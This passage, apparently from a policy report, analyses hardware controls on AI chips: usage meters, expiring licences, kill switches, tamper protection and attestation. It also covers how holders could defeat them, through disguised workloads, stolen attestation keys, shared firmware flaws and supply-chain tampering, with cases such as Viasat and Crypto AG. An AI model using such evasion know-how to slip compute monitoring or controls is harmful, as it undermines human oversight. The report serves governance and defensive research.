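The security blocks in Petrie's main design also contain no secrets. Each holds only the authority's public key, which can't be used to sign licences, whereas location verification fails if an owner copies the chip's private key. But a valid licence doesn't show where the chip is, so an authority that wanted to refuse smuggled chips would still need a location check or an inspection before each renewal.

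The most ambitious design puts a separate processor between the AI chip and everything else. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed this design, usually called flexHEG, in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. According to Ansari, the "guarantee processor" would sit in a sealed enclosure and monitor every instruction and data transfer to and from the AI chip. It could count operations without counting any twice, and enforce rules about more than quantity. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of scattered circuits, but anyone who defeats it defeats the whole control. Nobody has published a measurement of how much routing all traffic through a second processor would slow the chip.

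Only the counters and the ordinary firmware security exist so far; the security blocks and the guarantee processor are still designs on paper. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. That puts a working system five and a half to eight years away, and most chips sold in the meantime would have no meter. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about one kind of guarantee processor, which they think engineers could design and test in less than two years and then fit to existing chips. If they are right, it could cover at least some of the chips already in data centres.

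### What a meter can and can't show

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Ansari points out that the EU relies on developers to report their own totals and has no independent technical way to check them. A usage meter could provide that check.

To see what the meter would have to catch, take a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is roughly what an H100 manages in a real training run. There are 2,592,000 seconds in 30 days, so the chip performs about 1.04 × 10²¹ operations in a month. The number of chips needed for a training run of *C* operations in *T* seconds is

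N = C / (r × T)

If *C* is 10²⁵ and *T* is 30 days, *N* is about 9,600 chips. For the same run, 3,200 chips would take three months. The 2,400 chips that a smuggler reportedly moved from Malaysia to China could finish it in four months if they ran at the same speed.

The estimate depends on what the meter counts. Clock cycles give only an upper limit on the work done, because they pass at the same rate whether the chip is multiplying or waiting for data. Suppose a chip could do 10¹⁵ operations a second if it never had to wait. A regulator who saw only its cycle count and assumed the worst would have to treat about 3,900 chip-months as enough for a 10²⁵-operation run, although the real run needs 9,600. Many honest companies would use a number of chip-months between those two amounts.

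Even an exact count of operations doesn't show what they were for. A company could use 9,600 chip-months to train one large model, to train a thousand small ones, or to answer customers' questions with a model it already had. AI chips also run climate simulations. Each meter counts only its own chip's operations, so the authority also has to find out which chips were working together.

Software can make an informed guess about what chips are being used for from their pattern of activity. Training a very large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with regular bursts of communication between them. Ansari cites research in which classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. At that rate, a provider that ran 10,000 jobs would mislabel about 500. The figure comes from data centres where nobody was trying to mislead the classifiers, and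 no one has systematically tested them on users who were. O'Gara and colleagues expect evasive users to disguise their work with irrelevant calculations or divide it among several providers.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a more demanding method, which they call compute accounting. The data centre would keep a record of every job, and a verifier would re-run samples on computers that both sides trusted. The owner would have to account for only enough chip-hours to show that too few remained for a forbidden run. At the speed used above, a 10²⁵-operation run takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. A data centre with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so its owner would have to account for at least 7.5 million to rule out such a run within that month.

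But if the same data centre left a tenth of its time unexplained every month, those hours would add up to enough for the forbidden run in about five months. The verifier therefore has to keep a running total over the longest time a secret run might take. Scher and Thiergart think the whole task is difficult, partly because rival states would struggle to agree on a computer they both trusted for the re-runs.

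Some developers could stay under a threshold without hiding anything. Ansari describes how a company can improve an existing model with a modest amount of extra training, transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, or use more computation when running the model. The meter would correctly record a small training run in each case, even if the resulting model were as capable as one trained above the threshold.

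Better algorithms cause the same problem over time. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose using caps and offline licences as a worldwide "pause button" for dangerous training. They accept that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date, and propose that a panel of experts revise it regularly. Expiring licences suit regular revision better than a permanent cap, since the authority can change the allowance at each renewal. Choosing the new figure is harder, and a usage meter doesn't help the panel do that.

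### Stop commands and lapsed licences

People use "kill switch" for both remote stop commands and expiring licences. A chip with a remote stop command runs until it receives a signed order to stop, while a chip with an expiring licence needs new signed permissions to keep running. If someone cuts the connection, the stop command can't reach the chip and it keeps working, but a chip that depends on a licence eventually stops.

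Petrie chose the licence because an authority has no reliable way to send a stop command to a smuggled chip if it doesn't know where the chip is and the holder keeps it off the internet. Under a licence, the holder has to contact the authority to renew it. The drawback is that the risk of a lost message passes to the owner, including every honest owner with a broken connection.

Withholding a licence also takes effect slowly. Suppose the authority stops renewing licences for a data centre with 2,400 chips of the speed used above. If each chip has a week's allowance left, the data centre can still perform about 6% of a 10²⁵-operation run. With a month's allowance it can do a quarter of the run, and with a year's it can do three runs. Short licences give the authority more control but leave the owner less time to deal with a mistake.

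The effects of a stolen key also depend on the type of control. A thief with the key for a stop command could shut down every chip that obeyed it, while a thief with the key for signing licences could only keep chips running, which would defeat the control but wouldn't harm the owners. To stop chips that need licences, an attacker would have to prevent the authority from issuing new ones until the existing ones ran out. With either control, a thief who had the maker's firmware key might be able to use it to disable the chips.

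A different proposal in Congress relies on people to carry out a shutdown order. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill, sponsored by the California Democrat Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies. Because the company would have to carry out the order itself, it could first object or point out an error, but the order would not work if the company refused.

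The Chip Security Act states that it doesn't require a kill switch, but it doesn't ban one. The version Huizenga offered for the defence bill in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), also leaves the Commerce Secretary's other enforcement powers unchanged. It provides for yearly studies of possible improvements, including ways to prevent unauthorised use of chips.

Those studies worry some critics. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objected that the bill would have officials assess further mechanisms, including some that check a chip's workload, degrade its performance or shut it down. The assessment wouldn't require chips to have these mechanisms, but it would give a later Congress or administration a plan to work from.

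### Mistakes and interruptions

The most likely cause of a wrongful shutdown is an ordinary error, such as an official entering the wrong serial number or a record still listing a chip under a company that has sold it. Hardware faults matter too. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a false-alarm rate that would be trivial for one chip could disrupt training on thousands.

Petrie's blocks make this harder. Having so many makes the control hard to evade, but the chip works properly only if all of them do. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks that each renew twice a day, and that their failures are independent. To keep wrongful stops below one in a million renewals of the whole chip, each block would have to fail less than once in ten billion renewals. At one in a million, a data centre with 10,000 such chips would still see a wrongful stop about every 50 days. Renewing early would leave time to retry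 after a passing fault, but it wouldn't help if a block had failed permanently.

The licensing service can also fail. Petrie would make licences last for days, so that engineers had time to restore a broken connection, and would keep backup channels ready, such as satellite links or storage devices carried to the site. Those measures protect running chips better than restarted ones, because a chip's allowance returns to zero when it restarts. If a storm cut both the power and the internet connection to a data centre, every chip in it would need a new licence before it could resume work.

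In one calculation, Petrie assumes the service would cover a million chips with a thousand blocks each and issue two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. At that rate, the signing key, or others with the same power, would have to sit in machines that run around the clock and take requests from outside, rather than in a vault that is opened only occasionally.

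Losing the key permanently would be worse than an interruption. If an attacker or an accident destroyed every copy, nobody could sign another licence, and every chip that depended on the key would stop working for good. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places and separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one loss or theft affects only some of the chips.

The authority might also shut down chips deliberately, for instance in a trade dispute. According to Ansari, the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many states would refuse to give another country that much leverage over their computing. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several governments to approve a licence. This would limit what one government could force through alone, but a government whose approval was essential could still stop chips by withholding it.

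### The Viasat attack

No governance control exists that could shut down a large stock of AI chips, so the closest public example of the danger is an attack on satellite modems. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the American company Viasat.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) says that the attackers broke into the network's ground systems and reached the part used to manage customers' modems. From there they sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data that the modems needed to connect. Most of the modems lost outside Ukraine went offline within about 45 minutes. Viasat found no damage to the modems' electronics, no sign of interference in their manufacture and no evidence that the attackers had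 touched the satellite.

Viasat and the National Security Agency gave a fuller account at a security conference in 2023. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that between 40,000 and 45,000 modems went offline and that thousands never worked again. A second attack flooded the network with traffic, which kept customers from reconnecting. Viasat had written in March 2022 that it had no evidence that its normal software-update process had been misused. According to the later account, the attackers also reached a server that delivered updates to the modems and used it to send destructive software. Viasat still didn't know how they had first got in.

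The attack cut off most of the active Ukrainian modems on the affected part of the network. Air Force Magazine reported that Ukrainian military users were among those who lost service. The European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia blamed Russia that May. According to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA statement condemning Russia for its cyberattacks against Ukraine* (2022), the targets included Ukrainian public institutions and the armed forces.

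Most of the affected customers lived outside Ukraine. The German turbine maker Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022). Enercon said in a statement published by the wind-industry site evwind that the turbines had switched to automatic operation and were still producing electricity. Viasat's security chief later said the company hadn't known that a large wind farm depended on its service.

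Viasat had largely stabilised the network within hours, but restoring the modems took much longer. Some recovered through an over-the-air update. A factory reset could repair the others, but Viasat judged it quicker to replace many of them and had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems to distributors by the end of March. It sold through those distributors and often had no direct contact with the modems' users. The company later spent about six months building new infrastructure and moved the service to it.

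Reconnecting Enercon's wind farms took weeks of physical work. By 22 March, almost four weeks after the attack, Enercon had reconnected 677 wind farms and 618 were still cut off, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. Technicians replaced modems or moved sites to mobile networks, and many wind farms had no backup connection, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack*. Enercon didn't have more than 95% of the turbines back online until 19 April, according to evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*.

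The comparison with AI chips is closest for a remote stop command. A central system could already change all the modems, so the attackers didn't have to visit them or break into them one at a time. Neither the maker nor the attackers needed to know who relied on each device. An authority that could stop a million accelerators would have the same kind of system and would know little about the hospitals, banks or power companies whose software ran on them.

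With expiring licences, an attack would take longer to have an effect. The modems failed within an hour or so, but if an attack shut down a licensing service, chips already running would have a few days of allowance left. Engineers could use that time to restore the service or carry licences to the most important sites. If they failed, the result could be more severe than it was for Enercon. Its turbines kept turning without their connection because their designers had made remote control optional, whereas a chip with an expiring licence is designed to stop when it loses contact for long enough.

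Repair would depend on what the attackers had changed. A chip whose licence had lapsed would be undamaged and could resume work as soon as it received a new licence. If the attackers had overwritten the chips' firmware, technicians might have to visit each data centre, as Enercon's had to visit its wind farms.

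## Tampering by the holder of the chip

An AI chip's owner already has the device and can ruin a few copies while studying it, whereas the Viasat attackers had to break into a network before they could reach anyone's modem. Makers designed the security features on today's AI chips mainly for cases where a customer rents a chip and never touches it.

### Security built for cloud tenants

A cloud company often runs several customers' programs on one server. The customers don't know one another, and some don't trust the cloud company. Chip makers responded with confidential computing, which hides each customer's program and data, even from the cloud company, in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave. The enclave can also sign an attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted, as Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

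O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly protected users' secrets from other people, while a governance control on AI chips has to resist tampering by the users themselves.

According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's confidential computing, the chip derives the key that signs its attestations from a secret fused into it at manufacture and measurements of its firmware. A remote party follows a chain of five certificates from that key back to Nvidia, but the certificates would look the same if someone had copied the key out of the chip.

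In the RAND report that proposed offline licensing, Kulp and colleagues found that the H100's existing protections don't cover physical attacks on the chip's own operation (quoted in Ansari). They also called for more research to ensure that hardware controls can "remain secure even when in the physical possession of an adversary".

Engineers who build on these chips usually don't design against physical attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about how a developer trained or tested an AI model, assumes that the H100 is trustworthy and excludes attacks on the hardware, including swapping one GPU for another. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI laboratories that expect attacks by leading states, notes that the commercial products also exclude physical attacks. It adds that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on an enclave in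 the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. The owner of a Blackwell server therefore holds both the chip and the processor that its protection depends on.

The exclusion makes sense for a cloud company, whose guards and locked doors keep customers away from the chips, but much less sense for smuggled chips, because the smuggler has physical access to them.

Nobody outside the industry knows how well the AI chips themselves would resist tampering. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says they are probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a device's physical behaviour. It adds that independent researchers have trouble checking because the designs are proprietary. So the fact that nobody has published a theft of a GPU's own key is only weak evidence that the key is safe.

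### Resistance, evidence and response

Engineers distinguish three kinds of protection. Tamper resistance makes it hard to alter a device or extract its secrets. Tamper evidence leaves traces that an inspector can find. With tamper response, the device detects an intrusion and reacts, usually by erasing its keys. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for a device that no relevant attacker could alter with the skills and money they have, and doubt that anyone can guarantee such protection.

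Hardware security modules come closest. These are small sealed computers in which banks and other organisations keep important keys. The US government's FIPS 140 standard rates them on four levels. Petrie and Aarne (2025) surveyed the market in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* and found four devices at the top level, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although someone did break an older IBM model. The makers disclose little about how the protections work, so outsiders can't easily judge them. Petrie and Aarne think the best enclosures are very hard to defeat, but that a state could probably defeat them.

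Payment terminals, the card readers in shops, apply the same idea in a cheap, mass-produced device. They erase their keys when sensors detect that someone has opened the case. They are a better precedent for AI chips than cloud servers are, because a dishonest shopkeeper has physical possession of the terminal. But a stolen terminal key is worth only as much as the card fraud it allows before the bank notices.

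Ansari concludes from terminals and smartcards that protecting even a small circuit takes extra space, power and design work. Petrie's proposed security blocks have about 40,000 transistors each, which looks tight to Ansari once designers add protection against side-channel attacks.

Heat is another obstacle. A smartcard uses very little power, while Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so a sealed enclosure has to let air or liquid carry it away without giving an intruder a way in. Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure around a whole tray or rack of chips would be quicker to build than one around each chip. But technicians couldn't replace a failed chip without breaking the seal, and an intruder who got through once would reach every chip inside.

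The sensors also need power while a chip is in transit or storage, usually from a battery. Designers could instead derive the chip's key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure, much as Tee and Happel derive fingerprints from the chip. Damage to the enclosure would then destroy the key even with the power off.

How a device should respond to an intrusion depends on the control. For location verification, erasing the chip's private key is enough because the chip can no longer sign and soon shows up as missing. A licence is harder to protect this way because Petrie's security blocks hold no secrets, so there is nothing to erase that would stop the chip. Petrie and Aarne conclude that tamper evidence is enough for verifying what a chip has done, but that limiting its future use requires a device that permanently disables itself before the intruder can remove the limit.

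False alarms are expensive when they permanently disable chips. If they destroyed one chip in every thousand each year, a data centre with 20,000 chips would lose 20 annually, worth $600,000 at $30,000 each. If a single enclosure protected a rack of 72 chips, one false alarm would destroy more than $2 million worth of chips.

Scher and Thiergart consider it moderately feasible to build chips that destroy their own capabilities when someone tampers with them, and estimate that such chips are one to five years away. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) surveyed security specialists, who ranked a tamper-proof module for storing AI models eighth among the most important tasks in their field. The module is meant to protect the owner's models from thieves, but a control that restrains the owner would need much of the same engineering.

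### Attestation keys taken from servers

Since 2025, researchers have shown that physical attacks on server processors can be cheap. In October of that year, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. According to The Hacker News (2025), they extracted cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD servers, including, in some cases, secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. Anyone with an attestation key can sign a false report that passes as genuine, so a valid signature no longer guarantees that a report came from a protected enclave.

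The failure also affected Nvidia's chips. The team showed that someone with stolen attestation keys could run AI work on a GPU without the enclave's protection and still pass a remote check. Two other results from the preceding weeks had applied only to servers with an older type of memory.

*Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for checking AI developers' software without revealing it, puts the cost of the TEE.fail equipment at under $1,000. Neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix, according to SC Media. That is consistent with their products never having been meant to withstand physical attack, but it means a regulator can't count on an update to solve the problem.

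A second guarantee failed in September 2026, when De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) found in *DDRop* that the newest Intel and AMD servers could confirm that protected memory was encrypted but not that it was current. Using equipment they describe as small and low-cost, they interfered with protected programs on both makers' machines and forged attestation reports on Intel's. They coordinated the disclosure with both companies.

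In both cases the researchers attacked the server's main processor. They didn't extract a private key from an Nvidia GPU, so the attacks don't directly defeat a location check in which the GPU itself signs the reply. But the attacks do undermine any control that relies on the server processor to attest to the GPU or the software using it. For example, a usage report built on an Intel or AMD enclave would be vulnerable to tampering even if the GPU's counters were accurate.

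Attestation also has a weakness that requires no tampering. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. A customer could check a genuine machine and still send data to a different one, because the check covered the software but not the machine's location. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none solved the problem. For location verification, a landmark server can partly address it by measuring the delay added by a detour through another machine.

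The remedies proposed for cloud computing mostly depend on who has the hardware. *Attestable Audit* recommends that the machine be hosted by someone with no reason to cheat, such as a neutral cloud provider. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines, to reduce the danger from physical attacks. Either could help a regulator that already trusts the company running a data centre, but not one that suspects the chip's holder of tampering.

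Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reached a similar view of on-chip security before most of these results appeared. They studied how states could check compliance with an AI agreement even if another state was determined to hide violations. They found that verification through the chips' own features still faces "unsolved technical problems" and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust. Chips with inadequate security might need replacing.

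Several open problems concern basic parts of the system. Verifiers need ways to tell what a program is doing when its owner has disguised it, and to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. Engineers still have to develop thoroughly vetted, open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, and persuade chip makers to adopt them.

Baker and colleagues expect that determined parties will be able to get around both on-chip checks and checks by separate devices attached to the chips until research makes substantial progress. They are more optimistic about the longer term, and could outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified. They recommend combining chip features with methods that don't depend on the hardware, such as protection for whistleblowers. If a buyer of smuggled chips defeated the controls, its staff could still report it.

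### Three kinds of adversary

Whether a chip is secure enough depends on who might attack it, and the attackers in Ansari's three tiers have very different means.

Commercial evaders want to avoid fees, reports or limits. Ansari expects them to look mostly for mistakes in firmware and licence checks, or to rearrange their work so that it looks harmless. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can stop much of this, and high-end AI chips already have some form of both.

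Well-funded non-state groups can also attack the hardware, particularly if they work in countries that tolerate them. They can buy suitable tools, but Ansari thinks they would attack selected chips rather than processing chips on an industrial scale. The defence has to make evasion more expensive than compliance.

States have specialised laboratories that can examine and alter individual circuits. In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues assume that a leading state could put the equivalent of 1,000 experts on one operation for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. Ansari thinks even a state would find it uneconomic to alter thousands of chips one at a time, and considers a compromise during manufacture more dangerous.

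This is why Ansari would settle for tamper evidence against states, modelled on nuclear inspections under a treaty. Petrie and Aarne add that an attacker can defeat some older tamper-evident seals, but would struggle to do so unnoticed across a large share of a data centre.

Tamper evidence works only if the holder cares about discovery and lets inspectors in. O'Gara and colleagues cite a distinction between attackers who want to avoid being caught and attackers who don't care. A treaty member might belong to the first group. The holder of smuggled chips has already broken the rules and will never invite an inspector, so a broken seal has no consequences for them. Export controls therefore depend more than a treaty would on tamper resistance and response, which engineers find the hardest protections to build.

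### One chip or every chip

An attacker who copies one chip's private key compromises only that chip, but an attacker who finds a mistake in firmware shared across a product line may be able to use the same method on every chip in it. Anyone else who learns the method can repeat it.

The technical blogger struct (2024) compares hardware governance to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and software. The designs are similar, but after one person removes the lock from a film, everyone can copy the unlocked version. Nobody can copy an unlocked chip over the internet, so each holder still needs the hardware and may have to repeat some physical work. This protection disappears if a file alone can unlock a chip.

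Petrie and Aarne give an example from their own proposals, in which a chip would depend on firmware that it can decrypt only while its enclosure is intact. If one rogue employee of the chip maker leaked that firmware, chip holders could use it on every chip they had opened, and the control would fail even if the enclosure worked as designed.

Designers can try to make a successful attack harder to repeat on other chips. Under Petrie's proposal, an attacker would have to disable most of the security blocks on every chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design between chips, so that a method for attacking one version fails on others. They also note that an AI chip's useful life is around three years, so a maker that fixes known flaws in each generation forces attackers to start again. However, older chips keep their flaws, and some remain useful for years.

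An invented example shows why this matters to a smuggler. Suppose that finding a way past a control costs *F* dollars once, and that applying it costs another *c* dollars for each chip. Over *N* chips, the average cost per chip is

F / N + c

As *N* grows, the first part shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same. If each unlocked chip brings the smuggler *v* dollars of extra profit, the work pays only when

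N × (v − c) > F

Suppose one imaginary control has a weakness shared by every chip, which costs $5 million to find and $50 per chip to exploit. An attack on a second imaginary control costs $1 million to develop, but then needs $15,000 of laboratory work on each chip.

| Chips unlocked | Average cost, shared weakness | Average cost, chip-by-chip work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,050 | $25,000 |
| 2,400 | $2,133 | $15,417 |
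| 100,000 | $100 | $15,010 |

If an unlocked chip brings in an extra $10,000, the smuggler recovers the cost of finding the shared weakness after about 500 chips. On a shipment of 2,400 chips, the smuggler makes nearly $19 million. The second control is cheaper to defeat on a small scale, but the smuggler would lose $13 million on the same shipment and would not profit from any larger one.

A single laboratory demonstration therefore doesn't settle whether a control is useful. The $1,000 reported for TEE.fail covers only equipment. It doesn't include the researchers' work, which is part of *F*, or the labour needed for each further server, which is part of *c*. Once someone publishes or sells a method, *F* falls for later attackers, so over time a control depends mainly on keeping *c* high.

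Tamper response can raise the smuggler's cost further by destroying chips during failed attempts. If a chip costs $30,000, the work on it costs $15,000 and every attempt succeeds, each unlocked chip costs $45,000. If half the attempts destroy the chip, the smuggler must buy and work on an average of two chips for each one unlocked, which doubles the cost to $90,000.

Modifying chips one at a time can still become a business if it is cheap enough. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. The need for physical work on each chip is therefore not enough of an obstacle by itself. Protected chips may cost more to process, since the consumer cards had no enclosure designed to stop the work.

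### Smugglers, states and deterrence

Supporters of hardware controls can accept that a state laboratory might defeat the controls on any chip and still think them worthwhile. Smugglers want a profit, and most buyers want chips that work without expert help. If unlocking each chip costs more than it adds to the chip's price, a smuggler has no reason to do it. Ansari's standard for commercial evaders and non-state groups follows the same reasoning.

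The counter-argument is that states are the intended target. The Commerce Department's rule mainly addresses weapons and cyber-espionage, and a chip's value to a military programme doesn't depend on its resale price. In the invented example, a state that gained $60,000 of value from each unlocked chip would recover the cost of defeating the chip-by-chip control after 23 chips. Unlocking 2,400 chips would cost $37 million, less than 4% of the billion-dollar budget in the draft standard.

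A smuggler could sell locked chips to a customer with a state laboratory and leave the customer to defeat the control. If that customer paid the usual price, the control wouldn't deter the smuggler, and the boundary between Ansari's tiers would matter much less.

Supporters can answer that few buyers have such a laboratory. The Chinese buyers that C4ADS identified in procurement records were universities and research institutes. A state could unlock chips for all of them, but that would require a large industrial operation, and more people would know about it. If the state unlocked chips only for its most important military projects, the control would still keep much of the country's AI industry from using smuggled chips.

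Time could limit a state more than money. If its laboratory needs two days for each chip and can work on ten at once, 2,400 chips would take 480 days. The 9,600 chips needed to train a 10²⁵-operation model in a month would take more than five years, by which time most would be out of date. With 100 workstations, the laboratory could finish them in just over six months, so the delay depends on how many skilled people and machines the state can spare. A weakness shared by every chip would remove most of the delay.

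These calculations depend on how much a state would have to spend to defeat each additional device after the first. Nobody has published that figure, and Petrie and Aarne say it is difficult to estimate. Baker and colleagues recommend funding red teams, groups of experts who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. A red team could keep its methods secret and still report how long each additional chip took and how many chips it destroyed.

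## Equipment compromised before it reaches the buyer

The owner of an AI chip can be the victim of tampering as well as the perpetrator. If someone alters the chip during design, manufacture or delivery, which engineers call a supply-chain compromise, the owner may install it without noticing. There is no publicly confirmed case involving an AI accelerator. But spies and police have tampered with other equipment before it reached buyers, including cipher machines, network equipment, phones and pagers. The buyers were often governments, criminals or armed groups that had good reason to be careful.

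### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it for about $5.75 million. Miller (2020) told the story in the Washington Post article *‘The intelligence coup of the century’*, based on the two agencies' internal histories.

The company made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a weakened one for everyone else. The weakened machines encrypted messages, so they appeared to work. But the US National Security Agency (NSA) had influenced their design, and could sometimes decode in seconds messages that might otherwise have taken months. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines.

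Very few people at Crypto knew who owned the firm. When the agencies took over, they told only one member of the new board. The chief executives also knew, as did Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whom the agencies recruited in 1979 to bring their designs to the company's engineers. According to Miller, at least four other countries either knew about the operation or received intelligence from it.

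Some of the engineers came close to finding out. In 1977 the chief executive fired an engineer who had apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer who joined the next year, tested the products with a colleague, who became convinced that they could break one model's encryption with little effort. She later designed an algorithm that NSA officials feared they couldn't break. The company built 50 machines with it before executives noticed. They then put the weak version back into production and sold the 50 machines to banks.

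Customers had suspicions too. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina was convinced that its Crypto equipment had exposed its communications to Britain. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated device, and Argentina kept buying. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who knew nothing about the operation, and held him for nine months until the company paid $1 million, which the BND secretly supplied. Bühler then took his suspicions to the Swiss press. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed its purchases almost at once.

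The BND sold its share to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. The full story came out in February 2020, fifty years after the purchase, because journalists obtained the internal histories.

Nobody had proved by examining a machine that Crypto AG's devices were compromised, although the Swiss had tried. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, describes how a former head of research at Crypto told the federal police in 1977 that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it weaken the devices it exported. The army's signals office suggested obtaining an exported device, but didn't get one until 1982, from a neighbouring country. A year later it concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out manipulation. It had found only that the device's circuits didn't match the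 user documentation.

The police investigated Crypto again in 1994. They questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company, only two of whom could describe any alleged manipulation, and traced its ownership as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein. By then Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known for months that foreign intelligence services were behind Crypto, but it told the police it had no sign of this. It hid what it knew because it was using its knowledge of the weak devices to read other countries' messages.

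The Swiss government protected its own communications. Its cryptographers could examine the devices it bought and influence their design, and every check found that Crypto had sold it strong ones. They also found and fixed weaknesses in several types of device, and a different Swiss supplier had sold the government insecure equipment. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation concluded that a state can be sure of its encryption only if a domestic company develops and makes it. Most of Crypto's customers bought from Switzerland because they had neither the experts nor the industry.

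### Network equipment opened in transit

Crypto's owners controlled the company, but a spy agency can also tamper with an honest company's products while they are being shipped. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in an internal NSA newsletter, describes how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed surveillance implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. The article ranks these operations among the "most productive" of the unit that carried them out.

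One shipment was bound for Syria's state telecommunications company. After several months the implant contacted the NSA, whose analysts found that it also gave them unexpected access to the country's mobile phone network, which used the same equipment. They could collect records of who was calling whom and where the callers were.

The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the article in May 2014, in a book based on documents Edward Snowden took from the NSA. The agency and its intelligence partners knew about the interceptions, but there is no evidence that the manufacturers did. Photographs showed staff opening a box from Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, and Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama. The company also began sending some equipment to decoy addresses to hide the real customer from interceptors, according to Schneier on Security's *Cisco Shipping Equipment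 to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015).

Cisco couldn't offer its customers a test for the implants. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations*, published the same week as the book, stated that the company doesn't work with any government to weaken its products. It also noted that the documents didn't identify a technique or any particular Cisco product, so Cisco could give only general advice, such as tightening network security and watching for unexpected traffic. The Syrian implant took months to make contact, so customers would have to keep watching for a long time. A buyer who tested the equipment for a week on arrival might have seen nothing.

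### The ANOM phones

ANOM was a brand of encrypted phone that the FBI secretly ran and sold to criminals. In 2018 the FBI shut down Phantom Secure, a company that supplied encrypted phones to organised crime. According to Motherboard, someone who had worked in the trade became an informant and offered the bureau a phone company still in development. The informant, working with the authorities, added a hidden feature that gave the police a copy of every message.

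The informant also recruited the sellers, who had distributed Phantom Secure phones to people they had vetted. They started with about 50 phones, mostly for gangs in Australia, and satisfied users recommended the phones to friends, according to SpaceDaily. Demand grew quickly in 2020 after European police broke up EncroChat, a rival service. Eventually, more than 12,000 phones went to 100 countries, and the FBI collected over 27 million messages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

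The secret lasted about three years, until the police chose to reveal it. In June 2021 they made more than 500 arrests in two days, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FBI’s Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*, which also announced charges against 17 of the distributors. NPR Illinois (2021) reported more than 800 arrests across the whole operation.

A suspicious buyer could have hired a specialist to examine the app and find out where the phone was sending data. Most instead relied on people they trusted, who were equally mistaken. Vetting the distributors would have made little difference, since they were real criminals and many of them later went to prison. Companies that buy AI chips also rely partly on reputation, because few of them could examine the chips themselves.

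### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Lebanese officials counted at least 37 dead over the two days, including two children, and about 3,000 injured, many of them bystanders. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged in November that he had approved the pager operation.

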